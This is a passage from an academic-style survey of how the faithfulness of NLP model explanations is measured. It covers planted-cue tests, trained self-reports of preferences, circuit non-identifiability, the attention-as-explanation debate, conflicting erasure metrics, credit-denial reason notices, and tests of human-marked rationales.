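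Fact-checking is the only one of the four tasks where the answer helps verify the edit. An unedited model would identify Rihanna as a singer, so "No" is a sign that the edit worked. In the counting task, one question asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is 2 both before and after an edit that makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture, so the right answer doesn't show that the model used the edit.

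The fact-checking results still count against most of these measures. Excluding the two affected by ties, only Paraphrasing and CC-SHAP scored above 0.5 with both models, and only slightly. The measures may do better with larger models. With a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Paraphrasing scored 0.754 on fact-checking and 0.936 on counting, but only 0.396 on analogies. Sun cites this work in calling faithfulness an open validation problem as of November 2026.

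A more recent experiment suggests that such measures can overstate how much an answer depends on the stated reasoning. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) gave small Qwen3 models an artificial lookup task and compared editing the written reasoning with changing the numbers inside the model. In every condition, the answer appeared to depend more on the stated steps when tested with text edits than when tested with internal changes. The gap was largest on the easiest questions.

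### Models trained on known preferences

Planted reasons can also be quantities. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices for 100 imaginary agents. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between condos that differ in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each agent has a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and picks the option with the higher total:

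*total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅*

where *x₁* to *x₅* are the option's attributes on a common scale and *w₁* to *w₅* are the agent's weights. The models saw 50 choices per agent but never the weights. Because the weights are random, Macbeth is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so a plausible guess about what people want from a condo is no better than chance.

Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 50 new choices for each agent and used those choices to estimate the weights the models were actually using. These learned weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, in separate conversations so that the models couldn't look back at their choices. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the learned ones.

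| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports for other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 is well above chance but leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. Some of that unexplained variation could be error in estimating the learned weights from only 50 choices. The strongest correlation the researchers know of from similar studies of people is about 0.80.

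The comparison with learned weights matters because the models didn't learn the planted ones perfectly. If a model was taught to dislike high ceilings but still likes them slightly, a report that it likes them is correct. Researchers who can't plant or measure a reason in this way have to rely on a weaker substitute. For example, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to explain themselves using "pseudo-ground truth", the words that an attribution method ranked as most influential, so any error in the attribution method is also an error in the pseudo-ground truth.

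Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). Partway through training, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only about 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose about as well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. A model can therefore perform a task well without explaining its choices accurately, even when the reason for them is as simple as five numbers.

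Atkinson and colleagues had accurate and inaccurate reporters that made similar choices, so they could test a measure that doesn't use the reports. It compares the parts of the model that contribute to choosing with the parts that contribute to reporting. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, but the two groups overlapped, so the measure can't establish whether a single model reports accurately.

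None of this establishes that a model observes itself making a decision. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on choices may also have taught the models to give matching reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) likewise distinguishes stored self-knowledge from monitoring a decision as it happens. A stored report can still be accurate, but there is less reason to expect accuracy about a new kind of decision.

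### From planted reasons to natural ones

The main objection to all these tests is that planted reasons are too easy to find. A token such as "#0" is rare, unambiguous and decisive, whereas an ordinary classifier might combine a drug name, a blood-pressure reading and the patient's age, none of them enough alone. A method could find every planted token and still fail on such a combination. Precision dropped when Bastings and colleagues moved from one token to two, which makes this a serious worry.

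In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more natural cue, the names of actors. They inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the reviews. When the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, swapping the name associated with negative reviews into positive test reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. Swapping the name still lowered accuracy by about four points when names were even rarer and 20% of their appearances went against the pattern.

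Eshuijs and colleagues found that LIME and their own new method distinguished the planted names from random ones better than Integrated Gradients did. They designed their method after studying how these models process planted names, which may have given it an advantage. They also found that a few components late in the network respond to the name and push the prediction towards a label before the model has processed the whole review. If the model makes its ordinary predictions by gathering information from the whole text, a method that is good at finding names may explain those predictions poorly. They warn that their method might then highlight a period simply because the model had collected information there.

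Training can make a model's written reasoning more faithful for some kinds of cues but not others. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to prompts, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors one of the answers. They tested each cue's influence by checking whether the model's answer changed without it. For one large open model, the cues used in training flipped 35% of answers. Training made the model's written reasoning much better at revealing when a cue had influenced the answer, even for cues it hadn't seen in training. But the improvement didn't extend to cues that argued *against* an answer.

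Some evidence supports the other side. When Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report planted preferences, the models also got better at reporting preferences that nobody had planted. For GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This is encouraging, although the new reports were still about weighing five attributes.

If researchers made planted cues more realistic, they would know less about the right explanation. In the scheme that Zhou and colleagues use, the labels are random when *r* is 0.5, and raising *r* to 0.8 makes the original text informative again. A near-perfect classifier could then divide its reliance between the text and the cue in different ways. By the Shapley definition of credit, the cue's share should be at least 1.5 − *r*. This minimum is 100% when *r* is 0.5 but 70% when *r* is 0.8, so at 0.8 any share from 70% to 100% could be correct.

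Defenders of planted tests can reply that failing an easy test is informative even if passing it isn't. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers first try their explanation method on a model trained so that it is guaranteed to use a known feature. If the hospital's method misses "W9" when nothing else in the note could have mattered, the hospital has little basis for trusting it on ordinary notes, where the model's reasons are probably harder to find.

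This reply is convincing as long as the planted reason really is the model's reason, which is doubtful for the analogy edits. It also applies only to similar models. The plain gradient did poorly on the LSTM and very well on BERT, so a method that fails on one type of classifier may still work on another. The hospital should therefore run the test on a copy of its own classifier and include planted cues that resemble the mistakes it worries about, such as a drug name that predicts a diagnosis. A method that finds those cues would deserve some trust for that kind of mistake but could still miss others.

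## The case that faithfulness has no single correct measure

A planted cue like "W9" is easy to check because nothing else in the note matters to the classifier. When a model combines several cues, even someone who knows exactly how it works may be unable to give a single correct list of the words that mattered.

The earlier classifier predicts I10 if a note contains either "HTN" or "lisinopril". Even though we know the whole rule, the correct highlight for a note with both words depends on what a highlight means. If it means "this text is enough for the prediction", either word is correct. If it means "the prediction would change without this text", only the two words together are correct. If it means "deleting this one word would change the prediction", neither word should be highlighted.

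The weights (the settings a network learned in training) and the activations (the numbers it computes for a particular note) are a full record of the model's computation. But the record can run to billions of numbers, and reducing it to a few words requires choices about what to keep. This is different from a model having one true explanation that nobody has found yet. Sometimes a fact about the model is unknown, such as whether a hospital's classifier uses "HTN" at all, and better experiments can settle it.

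*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws a similar distinction. Estimation error is the variation in results between datasets, random seeds and settings. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit the system equally well, so collecting more data of the same kind may not help. Another failure is to measure one quantity and make a claim about a different one.

### Looking inside the network

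In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what algorithm a network runs by examining its parts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether being able to see every part leads to a single answer. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

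The researchers tried every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways, which makes over 45,000 explanations of one tiny network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

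This probably overstates the number of accurate accounts, because the full network might not need a circuit that can do the task alone. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' steps when the researchers changed the neurons' values. Both algorithms passed this stricter test, with 159 matches in total. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a justification for whatever an explanation omits, which should reduce the number further.

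Real models may not always be this ambiguous. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that in pre-trained language models, a different set of neurons can often do the same job when the model's confidence in its answer is low, but less often when it is high.

### The attention debate

Text classification researchers had argued about uniqueness several years earlier. Many classifiers at the time computed a list of numbers for each word, then took a weighted average of the lists using attention weights that added up to 1. People often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reason for the prediction.

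In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) took trained classifiers and changed only the attention weights, as much as they could without moving the output by more than 0.01. In one negative movie review, the original weights emphasized "waste", from "what a waste of time", while the alternative weights emphasized "was". The output was 0.01 with both sets of weights, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Jain and Wallace argued that the two words couldn't both be responsible, so highlighting either would be misleading.

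Hospital discharge summaries provided an exception. When a classifier predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights tended to change the output, perhaps because a few words strongly signaled the diagnosis.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that attention weights offer *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first. A classifier that reduces an average of 179 tokens to a single number can reach that number with many different weightings. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had inserted the alternative weights by hand, one review at a time, although the trained model had never produced them.

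To make the test fairer, they trained complete new models to copy the original's predictions while using different attention weights:

*loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention*

where a larger *λ* puts more emphasis on making the attention different. This worked, though the weights were less extreme than the ones inserted by hand. On movie reviews, one new model had an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should give pause to anyone who expects attention to provide one true, faithful account.

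They then used each set of attention weights to guide a simpler model that processes every word without its context. On movie reviews, the simpler model's F1 was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to differ. They conclude that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about the words. That seems right, but the test mostly shows that the original weights pick out words useful for judging reviews. If a model trained to differ did rely on odd words, its attention could describe it faithfully and still be a poor guide for another model.

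Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that multiple explanations are no problem if an explanation only has to be plausible, but this doesn't help anyone who needs a faithful one. A better way to settle the dispute is to separate how much weight a word received from whether the prediction depended on that weight. The classifier gave "waste" a large weight in the review, but the prediction didn't depend on it, because moving the weight to "was" made no difference. Jain and Wallace were testing for dependence, and attention can fail that test while still correctly describing one step of the computation.

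### Two measures that rank explanations oppositely

The same thing can happen with measures of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, gives a precise definition. Two measures, *F* and *F′*, are "rank-non-equivalent" if there is some model, input and pair of explanations of the same output, *e* and *e′*, such that

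*F* scores *e* as more faithful than *e′*, and *F′* scores *e′* as more faithful than *e*.

Suppose a note contains "HTN" twice and "lisinopril" once. Explanation A highlights both mentions of "HTN". Explanation B highlights the first "HTN" and "lisinopril". An invented classifier gives these probabilities for I10:

| Text the classifier receives | Probability |
|---|---|
| The full note | 0.90 |
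| The note without A's words | 0.60 |
| Only A's words | 0.85 |
| The note without B's words | 0.85 |
| Only B's words | 0.88 |

A has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. B has a comprehensiveness of 0.05 and a sufficiency of 0.02. A scores better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, because deleting its words removes every mention of the diagnosis, while deleting B's words leaves one. But B scores better on sufficiency, where lower is better, because its words include two kinds of cue and so come closer to reproducing the original output by themselves.

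All five probabilities are exact, so more precise measurement wouldn't change either ranking. A better identifies what the prediction depended on, while B better identifies what would have been enough to produce it.

Shanklin and colleagues prove the point for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, using an artificial model with four input features. Infidelity measures how well an explanation's scores predict the effect of changing the input. They construct three explanations, each of which scores best on one measure. The explanation with a perfect infidelity score gives the exact effect of removing each feature separately, yet it ranks last on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Those two measures test its top two features together, and the combined effect of features can differ from what their separate effects suggest.

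Their definition needs only one such case, so it doesn't show that reversals are common. If a classifier relies on a single word, as the ward-code classifier relies on "W9", an explanation that highlights that word does well on both erasure scores.

### The choices inside a measure

Shanklin and colleagues show that many measures have the same three components: the altered inputs to compare with the original, the response that counts in the explanation's favor, and the way to combine the results. In symbols,

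*faithfulness of e = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], for comparisons ω drawn from ν*

Here *ν* determines which comparisons to make, *ℓ* scores the model's response to each, and *𝒜* turns those scores into one number, often by averaging. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Here are five of them:

| Measure | Altered input | Favorable response | Combining the results |
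|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The highlighted words deleted | The probability falls | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the highlighted words kept | The probability stays high | Only one comparison |
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | The output changes by the amount the scores predict | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced by baseline values | The output falls further for sets with higher total scores | Correlation |
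| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Features outside the top-ranked ones disturbed | The probability hardly moves | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why measures might disagree. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as people do about fairness. They might agree on exactly what to measure but use instruments with different errors. Or they might share a general requirement that leaves details open, and fill them in differently. Shanklin and colleagues favor the last. All eight measures check an explanation against the model's outputs, so they share a standard of accuracy, but they define different quantities rather than estimating the same one.

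This conclusion follows partly from the method. Shanklin and colleagues' framework admits only measures that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, so every measure in it was bound to share that standard. The framework excludes ROAR, which retrains the model. It also leaves out the view that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation, which they mention as a possible rival. Some researchers may therefore disagree about the concept of faithfulness itself.

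Their other argument doesn't depend on the framework. An explanation can only be accurate or inaccurate if it makes a definite claim, and a highlight doesn't. It might mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted words, or that those words are enough to support it. A list of importance scores is just as ambiguous, because it could be a set of predicted changes, a ranking, or a way to pick the top few words. The instruction to "be accurate" is therefore incomplete until somebody states the claim. This argument is convincing, and the classifier with two interchangeable cues illustrates it well.

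### What readers take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg had already called faithfulness "vague and incomplete" in their companion paper on social attribution. They propose a more complete version, "aligned faithfulness", in which an explanation should accurately describe the causes of the decision and the model should also behave as readers will infer from the explanation.

Their main examples are systems in which one part selects words and another predicts from only those words. Suppose such a system receives the invented review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Its selector has learned to imitate human-marked spans, but it expects a negative label because of the word "Iran". It passes on "disappointed", which people would accept as a reason, and the predictor outputs "negative". The highlight correctly shows what the predictor received,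 but a reader would wrongly infer that "Iran" didn't matter. Training on human marks makes this problem worse because it rewards the selector for hiding a reason that annotators would avoid.

They also checked whether the pattern of highlighting could reveal the label. For three systems that sort news articles into four topics, they trained another classifier on only the positions of the highlighted words. It correctly guessed the system's decision 35% to 42% of the time, against 25% by chance. This doesn't prove that the predictors used the pattern, but nothing in these systems prevents them from doing so.

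Readers might take a highlight to mean that the words support the decision, that they are enough for it, that the system chose them before deciding, or that they include everything that influenced it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that select-then-predict systems guarantee none of these. They suggest having the model predict from the full text first, then selecting words and checking that the model makes the same prediction from those words alone. This guarantees that the highlight is enough for the prediction, though many highlights could pass, including trivial ones such as "nice" in a positive review.

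The same researchers also want to keep human judgement out of measuring faithfulness. The two positions are compatible if people decide only what a highlight claims, and that claim is then tested against the model's behavior. A coder can say that she reads highlights as "the classifier needed these words", but she can't tell from reading the note whether it did.

### Reasons for denying credit

Lenders in the United States face a legal version of this problem. When they deny an application, they must give the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues quote the official interpretation of the rule, which requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Their paper uses a procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo to examine which choices the setting can justify.

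The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It switches factors from the reference profile's values to the applicant's in every possible order and averages each factor's effect on the score. This average, called the factor's Shapley value, is its share of the difference between the two scores. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

The choice of reference can change the reasons an explanation gives. Suppose an applicant uses 60% of her available credit and has two late payments. Applicants who barely qualify use 55% and have no late payments, so comparing her with them points to the late payments. An ideal customer might use 5%, and comparing her with that customer could make credit use look like the main problem.

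Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting supports a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant see where she fell short. One of the regulator's example methods also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers illustrate it with a more favorable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

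The setting doesn't settle what to do when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the risk score, but only when both are present. Past delinquency and recent credit inquiries add 3 and 2.5 independently:

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
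| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both get zero, just as "HTN" and "lisinopril" did. One reason to use the Shapley method is that it avoids counting a joint effect twice. But the rule requires principal reasons without specifying how to divide joint effects, and Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open.

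### Could anyone pick a flattering measure?

If several measures are legitimate, a company might calculate them all and publish the best result. The vendor of explanation A could advertise comprehensiveness, and the vendor of B could advertise sufficiency. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument about explanations. A bank that has denied a loan doesn't want to help the applicant contest the decision, and it can choose among many explanations without anyone noticing. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists avoiding liability and raising profits among the possible motives. Even a fixed measure can be manipulated somewhat, since Hsia and colleagues inflated erasure scores without changing the predictions or highlights.

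Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much an analyst's choices can change an explanation. He searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. He tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 produced a usable circuit. He then converted each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement credited the model's early layers, and the next most common credited its late layers. Holding the evaluation metric constant reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

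Some of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, it was about 27%. The circuits also tended to get different examples right, with agreement barely above chance, so they can't all be accurate accounts of the same behavior. Several explanations can be accurate together, but disagreement among analysts isn't evidence that they are all correct.

Shanklin and colleagues reply that whoever chooses a measure has to justify it by how the explanation will be used. This rules out some measures that would make an explanation look good. A hospital that wants to know which words its classifier depends on needs something like comprehensiveness, so a vendor who reports only sufficiency has answered a different question. The argument also doesn't make every highlight acceptable. In the classifier with two interchangeable cues, neither erasure score ranks "osteoarthritis"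 above "HTN".

But the reply is weaker when the use doesn't determine which method to choose, as with credit factors that interact. A lender could plausibly defend whichever method gives the most convenient notice. It would help if the hospital or regulator chose the measure, or if the company had to commit to one before seeing any scores. Mahale suggests that companies list every setting a competent analyst could defend and report how often the most common statement appears. The loosest standard he considers is 80%, but in his own example the most common statement appeared only 41% of the time.

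Bordt and colleagues doubt that after-the-fact explanations can meet the law's aims when the two sides have opposing interests. They would rather have outsiders test the decisions directly, or require simpler models where no one is willing to trust the company's discretion. Their objection is much weaker when a hospital examines its own classifier, because the hospital has little to gain from misleading itself.

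## Whether the spans people mark are the ones models need

If models usually relied on the text that people mark, overlap with human-marked spans could serve as a measure of faithfulness, and much of the dispute would not matter in practice. Researchers can check whether they do by running erasure tests on the human-marked spans.

The coder's mark would score poorly with the classifier that relied on "lisinopril", since deleting "HTN" barely changes its output. But a researcher couldn't tell why from that result alone. The model may use other cues, as it does here. The annotation may be incomplete. If "HTN" appeared again on a later page, even a classifier that relied entirely on that abbreviation would barely react to losing the marked one. Or the removal itself may disrupt the model.

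Disruption is mainly a problem for sufficiency scores. A model may fail on a two-word fragment, whatever the words, because fragments are unlike its training data. But if the output hardly changes when the marked text is deleted, the deletion can't have disrupted the model much. A low comprehensiveness score therefore usually has to be explained by the other two readings.

### Six datasets and four kinds of model

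*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reports what its authors believed was the first systematic test of this kind. Four of its six datasets came from ERASER: the movie reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. The fifth, WikiAttack, contains Wikipedia comments in which annotators marked personal attacks. The sixth, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), contains single sentences from film reviews. SST's annotators had rated the sentiment of every phrase rather than marking evidence, so the researchers used a rule to turn the strongest phrases into highlights.

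They trained four kinds of model on each dataset: logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word; a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees; an LSTM; and RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model similar to BERT. They calculated sufficiency as 1 minus the fall in probability, so their higher scores are better.

RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but on five of the six datasets the human marks were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or the random forest. The marks were, however, more comprehensive for RoBERTa. Deleting the marked text lowered its confidence by 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset, and had much less effect on the two simplest models.

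Some of this comes from what each model predicts when it has no text at all. In one WikiAttack comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", the annotators correctly marked nothing. The model predicted "no attack" for an empty input anyway, so the empty rationale got a sufficiency of 0.971. To correct for this, Carton and colleagues compare each score with the model's probability for the same label on an empty text, *p(∅)*:

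*normalized sufficiency = [p(r) − p(∅)] / [p(x) − p(∅)]*

*normalized comprehensiveness = [p(x) − p(x∖r)] / [p(x) − p(∅)]*

Both scores stay between 0 and 1, and the empty rationale now correctly gets a sufficiency of 0. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applies these versions of the scores to cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

After normalization, weaker models no longer generally looked better on sufficiency. In FEVER, the gap in comprehensiveness between "supports" and "refutes" also closed, so it probably came from the model's default guess. A similar gap between positive and negative movie reviews remained. Normalization corrects for the default guess, but it doesn't help distinguish between other cues, incomplete annotation and disruption as explanations.

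Individual examples suggest that more than one of these readings is right. Two of them show incomplete annotation. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the FEVER annotators marked the release date but not the album's title, which is in the sentence before, and the marked text alone got a sufficiency of 0.005. In a WikiAttack comment with two insults, the annotators marked only one, and deleting the marked one changed almost nothing.

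An e-SNLI pair is harder to interpret. A man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the other, and annotators marked those two words as the contradiction. Deleting them lowered the model's confidence by 0.999, yet on their own they got a sufficiency of 0.002. Carton and colleagues conclude that the model hadn't learned that sitting contradicts lying down. That may be so, but the two words alone are also a very odd input, and disruption to the model would explain the sufficiency score as well.

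Incomplete annotation doesn't account for all the differences between datasets. Nobody asked the movie-review annotators to mark everything, and their marks cover only 11% of the text, yet these marks had the second-highest comprehensiveness for RoBERTa. Incomplete annotation could still matter a lot within a dataset. Carton and colleagues randomly dropped more and more words from each rationale and recalculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For the movie reviews, WikiAttack and SST, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell fast, as expected when any one of several marked phrases is enough for the prediction. In such texts, one phrase the annotator missed can preserve the prediction after the marked phrases are removed, so a low comprehensiveness score is weak evidence that the model used anything an annotator would have rejected.

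The scores also depend on when training stops. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after about one pass through the training data, but on FEVER the sufficiency of the same human marks kept changing, so small differences between two models on this test don't mean much.

### Retraining with and without the marked text

Carton and colleagues trained a second RoBERTa on the marked text alone and tested it on marked text, to find out how much of the trouble came from disruption. They compared its accuracy with the ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy on whole texts and on marked text.

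In four of the six datasets, at least one of the two models did better on the marked text than the ordinary model did on whole texts. On e-SNLI, the ordinary model lost a lot of accuracy on the marked words alone, and retraining improved it significantly. Apparently the marked words contained much of what a model needs, but the ordinary model couldn't use them in that form. On MultiRC, the ordinary model was more accurate on the marked sentences alone, although its average sufficiency of 0.85 meant it had lost some confidence. A fall in confidence doesn't necessarily mean the model lacked anything it needed to answer correctly.

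Retraining on the marked words deals with disruption, but in e-SNLI it also creates a cue that the ordinary model never had. The annotators knew the label when they marked the words, and they marked close to 40% of the text for entailment pairs but 16% for neutral pairs, where the rules allowed them to mark only the second sentence. A model trained on the marked words could therefore learn to predict the label from how much is marked and where.

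Deleting the marks and retraining on the rest avoids most of this problem. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, did so with cancer pathology reports. Oncology data specialists had marked the text that supported the primary site of the cancer while checking the output of an automatic coding system. The marked passages averaged about 14 words in reports of nearly 600, or roughly 4% of each report. The researchers trained two versions of Clinical-Longformer, a language model pre-trained on medical text, and tested all of them on full reports:

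| Training text | Accuracy, basic version | Accuracy, version with extra attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| Reports without the marked text | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| Marked text only | 0.801 | 0.780 |

Models trained without the marked passages did almost as well as models trained with them. Disruption to the text can't explain this, because it would have made the models do worse, and a report missing 4% of its words is close to a normal report anyway. Disruption could explain the bottom row, where models trained on 14-word fragments had to classify whole reports.

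The remaining explanations are other cues and incomplete annotation, and a further result points towards incomplete annotation. Metzner and colleagues measured how many of the marked words in test reports were among the words with the highest attention weights. The number was about the same for models trained without the marked passages as for models trained on full reports. The simplest explanation is that pathology reports repeat diagnostic words, so a model can learn them from mentions nobody marked. Some marked text may also have stayed in the training data, because the researchers seem to have made a separate copy of a report for each marked passage and removed only that passage. Each copy of a report with two marked passages would then still contain one of them.

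Like ROAR, this design says nothing direct about a model trained on the full reports, which could still rely heavily on the marked text.

### Giving language models only part of the evidence

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which need no retraining and routinely receive excerpts as input. The test used 300 items from each of five datasets: MultiRC, WikiAttack, Evidence Inference, SciFact and HealthFC. In SciFact, experts marked the sentences in research abstracts that support or contradict a claim. In HealthFC, the evidence comes from medical reviews and trials. Each prompt included a few worked examples. The table shows how often the models chose the right label, with GPT-4 first and Gemini second.

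| Dataset | Whole document | Marked evidence removed | Marked evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.893, 0.892 | 0.663, 0.666 | 0.827, 0.797 |
| SciFact | 0.843, 0.820 | 0.633, 0.587 | 0.907, 0.890 |
| WikiAttack | 0.777, 0.703 | 0.533, 0.563 | 0.917, 0.901 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.809, 0.767 | 0.721, 0.698 | 0.920, 0.893 |
| HealthFC | 0.733, 0.787 | 0.677, 0.687 | 0.850, 0.863 |

Human marks did much better here than in Carton's work with his earlier colleagues. On four of the five datasets, both models did better with the marked evidence alone than with the whole document, so isolating the evidence didn't disrupt them. The gains on WikiAttack and SciFact are probably inflated. A harmless comment in WikiAttack has no attack to mark, so keeping only the marked evidence leaves a blank input, which reveals the label. SciFact has the same problem with claims that the abstract doesn't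 address.

The middle column is less favorable. On HealthFC, removing everything the experts had marked lowered GPT-4's accuracy by less than six percentage points. GPT-4 might have found other evidence in the document, remembered the medical facts, or guessed, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

Elbakian and Carton also asked the models to quote their evidence before giving a label, and compared the quotes with the human marks. On three datasets, GPT-4's wrong labels went with much worse quotes. On SciFact, its average evidence F1 was 0.76 when the label was right and 0.11 when it was wrong, and on WikiAttack it was 0.85 and 0.15. On Evidence Inference, the drop was from 0.62 to 0.38. The difference was smaller on MultiRC and not significant on HealthFC. (Several of the Gemini figures can't be right as printed, since an average F1 of 0.81 can't go with an average precision of 0.39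 and an average recall of 0.41 on the same items.)

On SciFact and WikiAttack, GPT-4's recall of the marked evidence was about the same whether its label was right or wrong, but its precision was much lower when the label was wrong (0.12 versus 0.84 on SciFact). Elbakian and Carton infer that extra, confusing text often caused the wrong labels. The scoring may also explain part of the pattern. When GPT-4 wrongly calls a harmless comment an attack, it has to quote something, and any quote gets a precision of zero because nothing is marked. In these cases the wrong label guarantees the low precision, so the correlation is weak evidence of which caused which.

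They next looked at cases where the model had missed much of the marked evidence. GPT-4 still gave the right label in about 64% of its cases after they deleted that evidence. They take this to mean that the document usually contained other good evidence, so the annotation was incomplete and the model hadn't really missed anything.

Missed evidence doesn't seem to fully explain these results, because GPT-4 was right after deletion about as often in cases with missed evidence as in all cases. The rates were 69% and 68% on HealthFC, 64% and 66% on MultiRC, and 76% and 72% on Evidence Inference. Other evidence probably exists in some documents, but somebody would have to read what was left and mark it to show that it explains the results.

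The quotes also don't establish what the model relied on. Elbakian and Carton accept that a prompted quote is just more text the model generates alongside its label. They wanted to know whether wrong evidence predicts a wrong label, which is useful for a human checker to know even if the quotes aren't faithful.

### Do sufficient marks make better training material?

If sufficiency measures how much a model can get from the marked text, marks that score well should help most when researchers train models on them. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested this on six datasets with four small language models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) of 110 to 160 million parameters. Four of the datasets were a set of argumentative sentences, SST, e-SNLI, and HateXplain, in which several annotators highlighted the words in social media posts that they based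 their hate-speech labels on. The other two used existing grammatical and named-entity labels as rationales.

They added a second term to the training objective:

*loss = error in the label + mismatch between attention weights and human marks*

This helped about half the time. Average scores rose in 6 of 14 tasks for BERT and GPT-Neo, 7 for Pythia and 8 for ModernBERT, counting dataset variants separately. BERT's best result was a 14% improvement in F1 at recognizing arguments on topics absent from its training data. But sufficiency didn't reliably predict where the training would help. The expected relationship appeared only for BERT, and its correlation of −0.49 across six datasets was far from significant.

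Looking at single texts, Kamp and colleagues unexpectedly found that those where the model lost the most confidence without the surrounding words tended to be ones it had classified correctly. They suggest that the score captures how the marked words and their context interact. But much of the pattern may come from how the score is calculated. It measures the fall in the probability of the *correct* label, and a text that the model gets wrong starts with a low probability, which leaves little room to fall. With two labels, the fall can exceed 0.5 only if the model was right on the full text. Their plot for BERT on the argument dataset has exactly this threshold.

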